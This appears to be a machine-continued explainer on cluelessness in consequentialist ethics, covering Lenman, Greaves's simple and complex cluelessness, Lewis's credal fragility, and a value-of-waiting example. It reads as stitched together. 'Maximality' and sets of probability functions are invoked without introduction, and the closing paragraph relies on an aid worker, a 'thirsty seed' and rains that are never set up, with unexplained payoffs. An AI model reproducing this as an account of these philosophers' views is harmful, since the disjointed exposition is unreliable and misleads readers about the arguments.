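The philosopher James Lenman objected to consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong because of their consequences, because we know almost nothing about what our acts will lead to. Hilary Greaves replied by distinguishing simple from complex cluelessness. Helping someone across a road might lead, through a long chain of accidents, to a dictator in the next century, but not helping might do so just as easily. In simple cases like this, we can treat each unforeseeable effect as equally likely whether we help or not, so these effects cancel out when we compare the two acts. The expected difference between them is then the foreseeable benefit of helping, even though the future as a whole remains as uncertain as before.

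In complex cases, the considerations on each side are not symmetrical. In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Lewis (2023) compares donations to two charities, the Against Malaria Foundation and Make-a-Wish. We can be confident that donations to the first do more good in the short run, but their final consequences depend on many obscure questions. For instance, preventing children's deaths affects the size of later populations, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. If the short-run benefit is 1 and the long-run effects range from −5 to +5, the total difference ranges from −4 to +6.

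Such doubts stop some people from giving to charity. The doubts alone don't support keeping the money, because that has unforeseeable consequences too. Maximality permits both giving and not giving, while a much stricter rule, on which an act is permissible only if no alternative is better on any function, permits neither. Greaves tentatively prefers a third view, that it is indeterminate which act is permissible, because this best explains why people find these decisions uncomfortable. She also notes that most people choose a job or a degree without much distress, though those choices have the same structure. We would need a further premise to conclude that we should leave things alone, such as the worst-case rule for differences or a special reason to avoid causing harm.

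*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is more of a problem than she believes. If so, even helping someone across a road may not make a definite expected difference.

Lewis would rather avoid sets of probability functions. He thinks someone who is clueless can still have a single probability, but a fragile one that further investigation could easily change. The baseline and the difference then both have definite values, although these may not last long. Lewis also thinks that many questions about the distant future are extremely hard but not hopeless, and that it is a grave mistake to guess at them while working carefully on easier questions that matter less.

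A fragile probability can be a good reason to wait. If the aid worker gives the rains a probability of 0.55, planting the thirsty seed has an expected gain of 0.5. With a perfect forecast, they would plant it only if the rains were coming, for an expected gain of 0.55 × 5 = 2.75. Leaving the village alone until the forecast arrives is therefore better than planting now, as long as the delay reduces the expected gain by less than 2.25.
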